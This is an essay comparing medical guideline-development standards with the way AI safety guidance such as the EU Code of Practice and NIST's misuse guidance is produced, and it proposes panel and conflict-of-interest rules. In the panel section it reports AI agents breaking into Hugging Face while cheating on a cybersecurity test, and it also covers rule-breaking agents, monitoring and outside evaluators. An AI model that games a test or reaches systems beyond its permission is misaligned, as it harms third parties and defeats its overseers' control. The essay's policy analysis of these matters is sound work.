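| 3. Panel composition | 52% | Little or none |
| 4. Link to systematic reviews | 66% | Smaller gains |
| 5. Evidence and strength | 84% | Little or none (strength only) |
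| 6. Wording | 86% | Little or none |
| 7. External review | 81% | Little or none |
| 8. Updating | 73% | Little or none |

Professional support does not seem to be enough to change practice. Respondents strongly supported the standards on strength of recommendations, wording and external review, where guidelines barely improved, and were less keen on the conflict-of-interest standard, where guidelines improved most. This may be because journals require authors to complete disclosure forms before publication, whereas few people outside the panel ask how it chose between a strong and a weak recommendation. Some items, such as wording, may also have scored well in 2010 and had less room to improve.

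These percentages come from so few people that each respondent counts for four percentage points, and the gap between transparency and panel composition amounts to 11 people. The researchers chose whom to approach rather than sampling at random. Respondents to the two questionnaires came from more than 41 organisations, a good share of the 75 American bodies that had recently produced at least two guidelines, but some large bodies did not reply. The survey also didn't cover patients, insurers or the managers who set guideline budgets.

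Respondents complained that the standards were rigid and expensive, and some asked whether stricter rules improve guidelines or just add to their cost. Only two of the 22 people who answered the shorter questionnaire thought the guideline standards met current and future needs. Most people who answered the longer one wanted regular reviews of the standards, and 60% suggested every five years. They disagreed about who should be in charge, but almost half favoured an independent non-profit organisation, with reservations about which one.

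The researchers concluded that the standards urgently need updating. Wang, Liu and Chen (2025), in *Correspondence on "Needs Assessment for Updating Institute of Medicine Standards"*, agreed that the standards need updating but thought the urgency might be overstated, since "holds now" was the most common answer for every sub-standard. They suggested considering a sub-standard for revision if support for it falls below 80%.

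Wang and colleagues are right that reassessment isn't urgent. Even for patient and public involvement, the least popular sub-standard, only seven of the 25 respondents wanted it immediately. But 14 of the 20 sub-standards fall below the paper's 80% threshold, so applying it would lead to a large revision. Wang and colleagues also wanted the revision to incorporate existing tools, including the RIGHT-COI&F checklist on conflicts of interest and funding. That would help with reporting, though respondents mainly wanted requirements they had the resources to meet.

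The answers are several years old and predate the wide availability of large language models, although one respondent already described machine learning as a great time-saver in screening articles, with no standards to govern it. A new survey might find more demand for rules on AI and fewer complaints about the resources needed for searching.

### Who makes guideline bodies comply

Because the Institute and the Network didn't enforce their standards, pressure to comply has to come from organisations that guideline bodies depend on, such as journals. According to its *Editorial policies*, the Canadian Medical Association Journal (CMAJ) looks for guidelines that assess evidence with a tool such as GRADE, follow good practice as set out in AGREE II and, since 2020, adhere to the Network's principles on conflicts. "Looks for" leaves editors free to accept a guideline that falls short. The journal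 is stricter about concealment, treating deliberate failure to disclose an interest as academic misconduct, which can lead to an investigation by the author's institution or a retraction.

At least one guideline body changed its rules at about the same time. On 7 December 2019, the board of the Canadian Association of Gastroenterology approved a new policy based on the Network's principles, the *CAG Conflict of Interest Policy* (2019). The timing is consistent with a response to the journal, but the association may have had other reasons.

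A journal usually receives a guideline after the panel has finished, when it is too late to replace a chair with a conflict of interest or commission a missing review. It can therefore influence how a guideline is made only if guideline bodies know its criteria in advance and want to publish there. A body that expects a rejection can try another journal or put the guideline on its own website.

The National Guideline Clearinghouse could have applied more pressure, because many American clinicians looked there for guidelines. It had about 200,000 visitors a month, according to Sunlight Foundation's *Explained* (2018). But its entry requirements were low. In *Development, Identification, and Evaluation of Trustworthy Clinical Practice Guidelines*, the last chapter of its 2011 report, the Institute's committee complained of a "bewildering number" of guidelines of widely varying quality. The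 committee wanted the Clearinghouse to exclude guidelines without a thorough systematic review, stop accepting "Not stated" on its summary form, and have a separate public list of the guidelines it rejected and why.

The Clearinghouse closed in July 2018 because its federal funding had ended, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) report *AHRQ* (2018). That November, ECRI, the non-profit contractor that had run the site, launched a free replacement called the ECRI Guidelines Trust. Its entry criteria include publication within the past five years and a verifiable systematic review (Sender, *ECRI Institute Guidelines Trust*, 2019). Accepted guidelines receive a scorecard based on NEATS. Guidelines that meet only some of the criteria may still appear as a link without a scorecard, which Sender found confusing.

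The new collection was much smaller, with about a quarter as many guidelines as the Clearinghouse had in 2010. It held just over 700 when a foundation granted it $2.4 million to keep access free, according to 24x7. In a notice that was online in June 2026, ECRI said the site was temporarily unavailable while it reworked the platform, though it was still accepting guidelines from the bodies that write them. Both libraries relied on funding that could run out, and anyone who sets up a similar collection of AI safety documents would face the same risk.

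A third approach is certification. The Institute's committee considered checking every finished guideline, checking the plan for each guideline before work began, or certifying guideline bodies for a fixed period based on their usual procedures. It preferred the last option because it would take the least work. Its model was NICE's accreditation scheme, which began in June 2009. Staff compared an applicant's procedures with criteria based on AGREE, outside experts and the public commented, and successful bodies could put a mark on their guidance for three years. NICE could withdraw the mark if a body stopped following its procedures.

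Many bodies that write guidelines break their own policies, as Brems and colleagues found with rules on conflicts of interest. A certifier of these bodies would miss this if it read only their policies. It would also need to check a few finished guidelines from each body and publish what it found.

The proposal got little further in the United States. Wolfkiel and colleagues describe the Institute's recommendations to federal agencies as largely ineffective or unheeded, and their respondents disagreed on whether guidelines should be certified. China has gone further with individual guidelines. Wang and colleagues report that a working group there has ranked Chinese guidelines every year since 2023 using STAR, a tool that rates their scientific quality, transparency and applicability.

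There is little evidence that any of these gatekeepers improves guidelines. A library that rejects weak guidelines will have a better collection even if no guideline body changes how it works, so comparing accepted and rejected guidelines does not show whether the library's criteria led to better ones. Pressure from journals could explain the large gains in disclosure, but so could public payment records. Researchers could learn more by comparing how guidelines changed in a journal that adopted new criteria with how they changed over the same period in journals that did not.

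### Whether the standards are worth their cost

The Institute's committee expected its standards to raise costs for some guideline bodies and to make some small groups stop producing guidelines. The systematic review is often the largest expense, because panel members are usually volunteers. Global Down Syndrome Foundation's *GLOBAL Marks World Down Syndrome Day with Publication of Milestone Review* (2026) puts the whole guideline process at five to seven years. The foundation won a grant for the systematic review in 2023, the review appeared in March 2026, and the guideline is expected by early 2027. Until then, doctors have the 2020 edition, which doesn't cover cancer or sleep apnoea.

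Critics of the standards argue that well-chosen experts already know the evidence, so a full review for every question only causes delay. Schoenberg, Barker and colleagues (2017), in *A Comparative Analysis of Pulmonary and Critical Care Medicine Guideline Development Methodologies*, tested part of this argument. They took 67 questions from eight American Thoracic Society guidelines that panels had finished under the Institute's standards but not yet published. For each guideline, they recruited other experts, who did not know the panel's conclusions, to answer the same questions in up to three rounds of an online survey. These experts received no summary of the evidence, but they saw the group's earlier answers and comments before each new round.

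| | At least 50% of experts agree | At least 70% of experts agree |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that produced a recommendation | 67 of 67 | 55 of 67 |
| Same direction as the guideline | 60 of 67 (89.6%) | 54 of 55 (98.2%) |
| Same strength, where the direction matched | 43 of 60 (71.7%) | 29 of 54 (53.7%) |
| Same certainty of evidence, where the direction matched | 21 of 60 (35.0%) | 10 of 54 (18.5%) |

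The surveys took a median of 19 days, compared with an estimated 1,309 days for the guidelines. Schoenberg and colleagues proposed starting every guideline with such a survey. Where at least 70% of the experts agreed, the panel would adopt their recommendation without a systematic review and spend its time and money on the remaining questions.

The experts were much worse at judging the evidence than at predicting the recommendation. At the 50% level, their certainty ratings differed from the guideline's on 39 questions, and on 36 of these they rated the evidence too highly. At the 70% level, the match was poor partly because they often couldn't agree on a rating. They had no training in GRADE, which may explain some of the errors. But a panel that relied on them would probably make too many strong recommendations, which is already a common fault.

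Matching a guideline also doesn't make a recommendation correct, because the survey experts and the panels came from the same specialties and may have shared mistaken beliefs. The researchers chose the 70% threshold after seeing the results, so it might not work as well in another field.

The study does support one of the critics' points, that a full review may seldom reverse the direction of advice experts already agree on. The shortcut seems reasonable for low-risk questions of this kind, provided the guideline states that no systematic review was done. For a treatment that could cause serious harm, one wrong recommendation in 55 may be too many. The shortcut is also of little use to readers who distrust the specialty, because they would have to accept the opinion of its experts, who in the study were chosen by another expert in the same field.

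AI tools may eventually reduce the cost of keeping guidelines current. In March 2026, the medical search company OpenEvidence and AAO-HNSF, an American foundation for ear, nose and throat specialists, announced a system that flags recommendations that may need revision by comparing them with new research. The announcement is promotional. A guideline body should test how much important evidence such a system misses before relying on it.

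None of this shows whether patients do better when guideline bodies follow the standards. Seven years after the Institute called for research on this question, Schoenberg and Wilson (2018), in *Reply to Morice et al*, wrote that there was still a "lack of evidence" that the standards lead to better outcomes than less burdensome methods. No study since then seems to have answered the question.

Schoenberg and colleagues cite research by Gartlehner and colleagues, who found that GRADE-style certainty ratings, one of the methods behind the standards, were poor at predicting which estimates would remain stable. In the standards' favor, Ghadimi (2025) argues in *Identifying Methodological Gaps in Treatment Guidelines and Advancing Evidence Synthesis* that flawed systematic reviews can lead guidelines to conflict, for example on the choice of antibiotics for pneumonia. This is plausible, but she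 did not test whether guidelines that follow the standards agree more often.

A direct test would take many years, but a smaller one is feasible. Researchers would need to choose questions on which large trials were already under way, randomly assign each one to the full process or an expert survey, and then see which recommendations the trial results supported.

For now, a guideline body has to weigh the cost of each standard separately. Publishing declarations of interest, votes and reasons costs little and lets readers check the panel's work, so it is worth doing even without proof that patients benefit. A new systematic review for every question is harder to justify on the present evidence. A body with little money could use someone else's recent review or write a guideline that covers fewer questions.

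## How AI safety best-practice documents are made now

No clinical guideline standard covers AI safety best-practice documents, but some of the people who write them already follow procedures similar to those used in medicine. Two documents are useful to compare because the bodies that produced them have described their process: the safety and security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and the US government's guidance on the misuse of AI models.

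The Code's safety and security chapter advises companies with the most advanced models on how to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. These duties cover "systemic risks", such as large-scale threats to public safety or fundamental rights from especially capable models. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The chapter was published on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency and copyright.

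The American document is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, written by the U.S. AI Safety Institute when it was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is meant to help AI developers stop people from deliberately using their models to cause harm, for example by making weapons or attacking computer networks. The latest version is a second public draft from January 2025. The comment period closed that March, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists no final version since then.

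NIST has since worked faster on a related subject. On 16 October 2026, it and two security agencies published ten practices for incidents in which AI agents break their operator's rules during training or testing, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The document's title uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, as a recent executive order requires in official communications.

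All three documents come from public bodies, so they show little about how reports are made at industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, which several AI developers founded.

### Who wrote the documents

The Code's drafting group looks much like a guideline panel. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, asked academics and other independent experts to volunteer as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) listed three criteria: expertise in the topic, the ability to run a large drafting process, and independence. According to the European Commission, the Office appointed 13 people, a number within the range of 10 to 20 that the Guidelines International Network suggests for a panel. But the Code's three chapters had separate authors, so fewer than 13 people wrote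 the safety chapter.

More than 1,400 people from companies, universities, civil society, rightsholders' groups and governments took part in the wider process. Most belonged to the plenary, an assembly that commented on the drafts. AI developers and industry associations could join only if they had or planned operations in the EU. Civil society groups needed a presence there and had to show that they represented the people they spoke for. Academics could join from anywhere and took part as individuals, much as NICE's committee members do.

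Clinicians are the intended users of a guideline, and they usually sit on the panel that writes it. AI developers are the intended users of the Code, but the AI Office reserved the drafting posts for independent experts and invited developers to separate workshops with those experts. The nearest equivalent to patients is probably the people whom a dangerous model could harm. Civil society groups could speak for them in the plenary, but the call did not reserve any of the chair positions for them.

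NIST's misuse guidance has no named authors. Its title page lists the Institute and the officials then in charge of the Commerce Department and NIST. A reader can't tell whether a biologist, a security specialist or someone who had recently worked for an AI developer helped write it. The draft would lose points on AGREE II's item on panel membership even if NIST had chosen an excellent team.

### Money and interests

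The European AI Office set a stricter rule on conflicts of interest than the medical standards of the Institute of Medicine and the Network, which both allow exceptions. Chairs and vice-chairs could have no financial or other interest that might affect their independence, and candidates had to declare any direct or indirect interests when they applied. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) states that the Office selected the chairs for their independence, "including absence of financial interests".

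The call did not define a disqualifying interest or say who would judge the declarations. It did not ask chairs to update their declarations, although the drafting lasted most of a year and a chair could have accepted consulting work from an AI developer in that time. The Office said only that it "might" publish the declarations and CVs. Without them, outsiders have to trust the Office's judgement about which interests mattered.

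The chairs and participants worked without pay, and the Office expected to hire a contractor for logistics. Unpaid posts avoid fees from interested parties, but someone still has to fund the time they take. The call was for weekly work, with some intensive periods, between September 2024 and April 2025, which is easier for people whose employers will support them. If a chair's employer receives money from AI developers, the chair should declare it.

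NIST is a federal agency, so public money presumably paid for the misuse guidance. The draft's table of contents lists no section on the authors' interests. US law restricts federal employees from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, so the authors may have declared their interests to the agency, but the law doesn't give readers a way to check those declarations.

### Evidence and certainty

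Neither body describes a systematic search for evidence. The Code's third draft lists its sources as feedback on earlier drafts, the literature on AI governance, international approaches, industry practice, and the experience of AI developers and working group members. It does not explain the method for searching these sources or for deciding what to leave out.

Much of the material came from the participants. The AI Office's open consultation before drafting drew more than 430 responses, according to the European Commission's page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The chairs were to write the first draft from these. A consultation is a good way to learn what companies already do, but companies and campaigners will usually send the evidence that supports their position. A systematic review partly corrects for this by also looking for studies that nobody had a reason to submit.

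Under the call, the final Code was also meant to reflect the different submissions "as far as possible" while putting the law into effect convincingly. A guideline panel is supposed to judge comments by the evidence behind them. The Code, by contrast, had to fill in the details of a law that companies would have to follow. A compromise between participants may make the Code easier to adopt, but it doesn't show that the agreed measure reduces risk.

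NIST's draft supports its claims with numbered references, but its table of contents lists no section on how they were found or selected. The draft is unusually frank about uncertainty, calling current approaches to misuse risk "still nascent" and listing seven difficulties. For example, a simple test may suggest that a model has a dangerous capability that more realistic tests do not confirm. Safeguards often fail when someone rewords a harmful request, and few techniques exist for testing whether they would work in practice.

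These warnings apply to the whole document, so an AI developer with a limited budget can't tell which practices have good support. Advice on protecting a model from theft can draw on long experience in computer security, while methods for predicting how criminals would use a new model have a much shorter record. A panel using GRADE would rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome.

The incident practices draw on established frameworks for handling cybersecurity incidents and on a NIST centre's experience testing advanced models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Under GRADE, most of this would count as indirect evidence. The new practices cover incidents in which an AI system is the source, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target, as the National Law Review explains. Steps that work against an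 outside intruder may also contain an AI agent, but someone would need to test that.

A panel must still search the literature when studies are scarce, because the Institute of Medicine accepts a systematic review that finds little. NIST showed it can do such work in a different document, AI 800-4, which combined practitioner workshops with a systematic literature review to identify current practices and challenges.

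### Outside review and replies to comments

Both bodies asked for much more outside comment than many medical societies do. The Code went through three rounds of consultation, with more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. The AI Office published the drafts for anyone to read, but only registered participants could join the drafting rounds, and they had two weeks after each meeting to comment in writing. NICE allows four weeks for comments on its guidance on new procedures, even though that guidance is usually much shorter than the Code.

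AI developers had more access than other participants because they had workshops with the chairs. The AI Office promised to write minutes of these workshops and share them with the plenary, which let rival companies and civil society groups see what AI developers had asked for. It did not promise to share them with the public.

After publication, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the Code was an adequate way to comply with the Act. This was an outside check on the 13 experts' work, but a reviewer of a medical guideline would also check whether the evidence was complete and supported each recommendation.

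NIST received comments from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society on its first draft, from July 2024. In NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the agency summarises what it changed:

- a new appendix on measuring misuse risk
- two appendices applying the guidance to chemical and biological risks and to cyberattacks
- a clearer focus on marginal risk, the extra risk that a particular model adds
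- changes to make the advice usable for open models, which anyone can download
- advice for other organisations that handle models, such as cloud companies

Readers can see from this how the text changed, but not which suggestions NIST rejected or why. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The second draft does discuss open models more, but other commenters may have asked for this too. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024) gives a public docket number for the second consultation, so readers can look for the comments there. They would still need NIST's replies to learn how it weighed the comments.

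The incident practices had a narrower review. NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents in May 2026, and members of one task group in its consortium gave feedback on the practices. That group specialises in what AI agents can do and how to monitor and contain them. It was well placed to find technical mistakes, but its members may share assumptions that reviewers from outside the group would have challenged.

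Speed is one reason to accept a lighter process. The Code appeared 345 days after the AI Office invited participants, although the Office had planned to finish in nine months. The American Thoracic Society guidelines that Schoenberg and colleagues studied took more than three years. Guidance on current AI models would probably be obsolete by the time it was published if it took that long. But replying to comments takes much less time than a full systematic review, and the AI Office and NIST already had staff or experts reading every submission.

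### Dates for revision

The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, with the first review due by July 2027. It may also update the Code sooner in response to new technology, changes in the risks, or experience with applying the Act. Shekelle and colleagues proposed similar triggers for updating clinical guidelines, and recommended reassessing them every three years. The Code's interval is shorter, but AI models also change faster than most treatments, so the triggers for early updates matter more.

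From August 2025 to August 2026, the Commission's AI Office treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. The Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories that works on applying the Code consistently. The adjustment period and the taskforce together resemble a pilot. The original AGREE instrument had a separate item on whether a guideline's users had tried it out. A pilot before publication would have been better, because its results could still have led to changes in the text.

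The opening chapters of NIST's draft give no date for review. The draft relied partly on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked five days after the draft's release. NIST had other legal grounds for the work, but a document without a final version or a review date can remain in use long after work on it has stopped.

### How the two documents compare

The ratings below are based on an informal reading of what the AI Office and NIST have published about their work, and are not AGREE II scores. "Not found" means the step does not appear in the main descriptions of the process, though the AI Office or NIST may have taken it.

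| Question | EU Code | NIST misuse guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it, and how did the body choose them? | Reported: 13 experts, chosen by published criteria | Partly reported: the Institute, with no named authors |
| Who paid? | Partly reported: chairs worked unpaid, and the AI Office ran the process | Partly reported: a federal agency wrote it, with no cost given |
| Did the authors declare interests? | Reported: candidates declared them on applying | Not found |
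| Did the body publish them? | Partly reported: it said it might | Not found |
| Did it act on them? | Reported: it excluded chairs with financial interests | Not found |
| Was there a systematic search? | Not found | Not found |
| Did the authors rate certainty? | Not found | Partly reported: general warnings, with no rating for each practice |
| Who reviewed it? | Reported: registered participants, in three rounds | Reported: more than 70 experts on the first draft, then a second consultation |
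| Did the body answer comments in public? | Not found | Partly reported: a summary of the main changes |
| Is there a date for revision? | Reported: at least every two years | Not found |

The Code meets or exceeds medical standards on excluding financial conflicts, showing drafts to the public and planning a review. NIST's draft meets the standard on public comment. Both fall short on searching for evidence, rating certainty for each recommendation and answering comments.

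Companies' willingness to sign the Code is weak evidence that they trust the process used to write it. The Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Signing reduces a company's administrative burden under the Act, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models. A company could therefore sign to make compliance easier, or refuse because it dislikes the obligations, whatever it thinks of the Code's methods.

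### Why full AGREE II scores would mislead

Scores for each document on AGREE II's six domains would be hard to interpret, even though they would look more precise than the table, because the AGREE Next Steps Consortium did not design AGREE II for organisational advice, such as who should approve a model's release or how a company should monitor its use.

Some AGREE II items have no obvious meaning for such advice. One concerns the views of the target population, which in medicine usually means patients. For an AI model, it could mean the company's customers, the possible victims of misuse or the whole public. Two appraisers who chose different groups would score the Code differently on stakeholder involvement, even if they agreed on how the AI Office ran the process.

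AGREE-HS, a related instrument for health-systems guidance, is a closer fit. It is meant for documents on how to organise, pay for and deliver health care, and has only five items: the topic, the participants, the methods, the recommendations and how practical they are to carry out. All five make sense for guidance addressed to an AI developer, but the instrument was designed for health care, so it too would need testing on AI safety documents.

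### AGREE II scores for AI guidance in medical imaging

In *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology*, Ochman, Korbaś and colleagues (2026) used AGREE II to appraise 16 checklists, position statements and frameworks on AI in medical imaging. They kept all 23 items and the seven-point scale, but wrote their own rules for applying each criterion to documents that are not clinical guidelines. They tried the rules on three documents before the formal appraisal. When the two appraisers' ratings of an item differed by two or more points, they discussed what the criterion meant but kept their original ratings, so the published scores still reflect their disagreements.

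| Domain | Median score | Range | Agreement between appraisers (ICC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and purpose | 72.2% | 61.1–94.4% | 0.78 |
| Stakeholder involvement | 58.3% | 44.4–63.9% | 0.78 |
| Rigour of development | 35.4% | 22.9–54.2% | 0.78 |
| Clarity of presentation | 86.1% | 77.8–88.9% | 0.31 |
| Applicability | 74.0% | 62.5–87.5% | 0.72 |
| Editorial independence | 75.0% | 33.3–91.7% | 0.36 |

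The documents were clear and practical but gave little detail about how they were developed. None would meet the common threshold of 60% for rigour. Ochman and colleagues nevertheless recommended four of them outright and the other 12 with modifications. They argue that the low scores reflect poor reporting and don't necessarily make the advice less valuable. That argument is reasonable for a checklist of what researchers should disclose, which may not need a large evidence review, but it is less convincing for advice on which software a hospital should trust.

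The documents closest to AI safety guidance had particularly low scores for rigour. A Canadian framework for evaluating AI software before a hospital adopts it scored 87.5% for applicability but 30.2% for rigour. A cybersecurity checklist for radiology departments scored 79.2% for applicability and 22.9% for rigour. The AI Office's and NIST's documents would probably have a similar gap, since both contain detailed practical advice but don't describe a systematic search.

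The scores also show the limits of adapting the instrument. Twelve of the 16 documents received exactly 72.2% for scope and purpose, so that domain hardly distinguished between them. Appraisers agreed poorly on editorial independence, so comparing two documents on that score is risky. Because the appraisers used their own rules, a score of 35% for rigour here may not mean the same as 35% for a clinical guideline. Ochman and colleagues registered their review in August 2026, almost ten months after their literature search, so the registration doesn't show that they fixed the rules before they saw the documents.

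Their review also describes QUAIDE, a document on early studies of AI in endoscopy that reports its methods much more fully. It contains 18 recommendations from an international panel of 32 experts. The panel voted anonymously in a Delphi process, set its threshold for consensus in advance, and explained how it changed or removed statements between rounds. These steps meet the Guidelines International Network's requirement that a panel decide before it starts how it will reach agreement. They don't require a large body of research, so a panel writing an AI safety document could follow them too.

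## Who could write, fund and oversee AI safety best-practice documents

AI developers will follow a best-practice document willingly only if their engineers think the advice is good. The engineers must believe that its writers know how companies train and run large models, that no rival gains from the advice, and that a working team could carry it out. Outsiders need to believe that the companies did not write their own rules. "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," said Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a sponsor of one of California's new audit laws, in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

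It is hard to satisfy both engineers and outsiders. Engineers would most readily trust a panel of other engineers from AI developers, but outsiders would trust that panel least. Companies that compete with the panel members' employers might object to it too. A costly test before every release burdens a small company more than a large one, and advice to keep a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) secret rules out open models. If staff from large companies with closed models wrote either recommendation, their competitors would have good reason to be suspicious.

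Nobody seems to have published a survey or interview study on which safety guidance AI practitioners trust. The indirect evidence comes mostly from companies and their lobbyists. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, complained that an Illinois audit bill would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations" without established national standards. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. But Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

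These statements suggest that companies want clear criteria and confidentiality, but they don't show whether an engineer would change a test because a document recommended it. Researchers could find out fairly cheaply by showing engineers at several companies the same recommendation and asking whether they would follow it. Each engineer would be told, at random, that it came from an industry group, a government institute or an independent panel.

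### Who should sit on the panel

The table below is a proposal that adapts the Institute of Medicine's third standard, on panel composition, to AI safety.

| Role in medicine | Counterpart in AI safety | What they would contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist clinicians | Researchers who train, test or monitor the most capable models | How the models behave, and where current tests fail |
| General clinicians | Security, operations and release staff, some of them from smaller companies | Whether a team could carry out the advice, and at what cost |
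| Methodologists | Specialists in evidence synthesis, statistics and measurement, mostly from outside AI | The search for evidence, the certainty ratings, and a check that the advice follows from them |
| Patients | People from organisations that an AI system has harmed | What happens to those on the receiving end of an incident |
| Patient advocates | Civil society groups that speak for the wider public | Which risks people would accept, and in return for what |

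The patient's role is the hardest to fill, because most people a dangerous model could harm have not been harmed yet. Recent incidents have produced a few candidates. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts how OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. A security engineer who dealt with that break-in could tell the panel which warnings arrived too late, but might also have a conflict of interest, since Hugging Face is in early talks to evaluate Anthropic's models.

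As in medicine, the chair needn't be an expert on the topic. A methodologist with no ties to AI developers could do the job and would reassure outsiders. The researchers and operations staff could then concentrate on explaining the systems.

### Evidence that only company staff have seen

A panel without inside knowledge could easily give advice about the wrong stage of a model's development. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier. Risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. Apollo wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in concluding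 that such evaluators are necessary, but its example supports the narrower claim that tests shortly before release can come too late.

Staff could give the panel this information as witnesses, if their employers let them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026 for violating its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. The dismissals are likely to make other employees cautious. Before interviewing staff, a panel should therefore get the company to confirm in writing what they may discuss and that it will not punish them for discussing it.

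Another option is to use embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to admit them. The next table compares Anthropic's terms for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, with OpenAI's terms for Apollo, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
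|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, including versions saved during training, with relevant data, records and researchers |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions. | Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. |
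| Response to redactions | METR may question them publicly without revealing what they hide. | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions. |

Another limit in Apollo's agreement that matters for a panel is that Apollo can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, but he argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

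Such reports could become the panel's best evidence on what happens inside companies. The panel would have to treat redactions as gaps in that evidence. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that lawmakers let evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company can't pass by withholding information. The panel could adopt the same rule. If a company claimed that its monitoring was adequate but refused to show how often the monitoring failed, the panel would record the refusal and give the claim no weight.

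### Industry ties in AI research

Recruiting panel members from outside companies doesn't remove conflicts of interest. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites 2020 research by Abdalla and Abdalla that found a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point worked for large technology companies or received direct funding or awards from them.

*Pitfalls* also reports that five of the 17 authors of an article on AI policy by Bommasani and colleagues had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies that regulation might affect. People in the field could probably have recognised these names, but a legislator might have taken all 17 for disinterested academics. *Pitfalls* criticises the approach to policy that the article supports, but anyone can check the affiliations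 it lists.

Researchers also disagree about what they need to declare. Most know to report payments and shares, but not all report past funding, special access to data or collaboration with a company, according to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025). These less obvious ties are likely to be common on an AI safety panel, because researchers often can't study a closed model without the company's help.

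Simple counts of industry papers miss many papers with industry ties. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a study of research on how computers process language, counts a paper as industry work if at least one author has an industry affiliation. That definition leaves out papers by a university professor whose students depend on a company's grant.

Industry money may also affect which studies a panel notices. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that papers funded by large technology companies were cited more, and that their citations were more insular and favoured recent work. Some of these papers may deserve the attention, because large companies have more data, computing power and skilled staff. But a panel that relied on the best-known papers would probably read too much industry-funded research, and a systematic review would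 reduce this bias.

None of this research tests whether financial ties change the advice AI experts give. Medicine has some estimates of that effect. The case for conflict-of-interest rules in AI rests on those estimates, on reasoning about incentives, and on evidence that ties are common and disclosure is patchy.

### Which interests should count

The treatments in this table are also a proposal. They follow the Guidelines International Network's rule that nobody with a direct financial conflict of interest should decide a recommendation.

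| Interest | Example | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Salary or equity | An engineer at an AI developer, or a former one who kept shares | Direct financial conflict: the person advises but doesn't vote. |
| Evaluation contract | A firm that an AI developer pays to test its models | Direct financial conflict: the person advises but doesn't vote. |
| Donated computing power or model access | Free use of a model for safety tests | The member declares it. It bars a vote if the member can use it for other work. |
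| Philanthropic grant | A foundation's grant for safety research | The member declares it. It bars a vote if the donor has a large stake in an AI developer. |
| Public position | A signature on an open letter about regulation | The guideline body balances it with other views. |

Medicine's remedy for conflicts of interest from shares is to sell them, but that may not be possible here because employees of a private company often can't sell when they choose. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that, under the state's new law, auditors may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. This waiting period keeps people from judging their own recent work, but a former employee can still hold shares when it ends.

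Evaluators can have other business with the companies they assess. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). In an open letter that Tom's Guide describes, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rule out equity and financial or operational dependence. A firm as large as Accenture may not depend on Anthropic, but it has reasons to stay on good terms with an important supplier.

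Evaluators also stand to gain if a panel recommends more outside testing, even if they take no money from AI developers, much as a radiologist stands to gain if a panel recommends more mammograms. An evaluator should therefore not vote on whether developers should hire evaluators, but could still vote on other questions, such as how to protect a model from theft.

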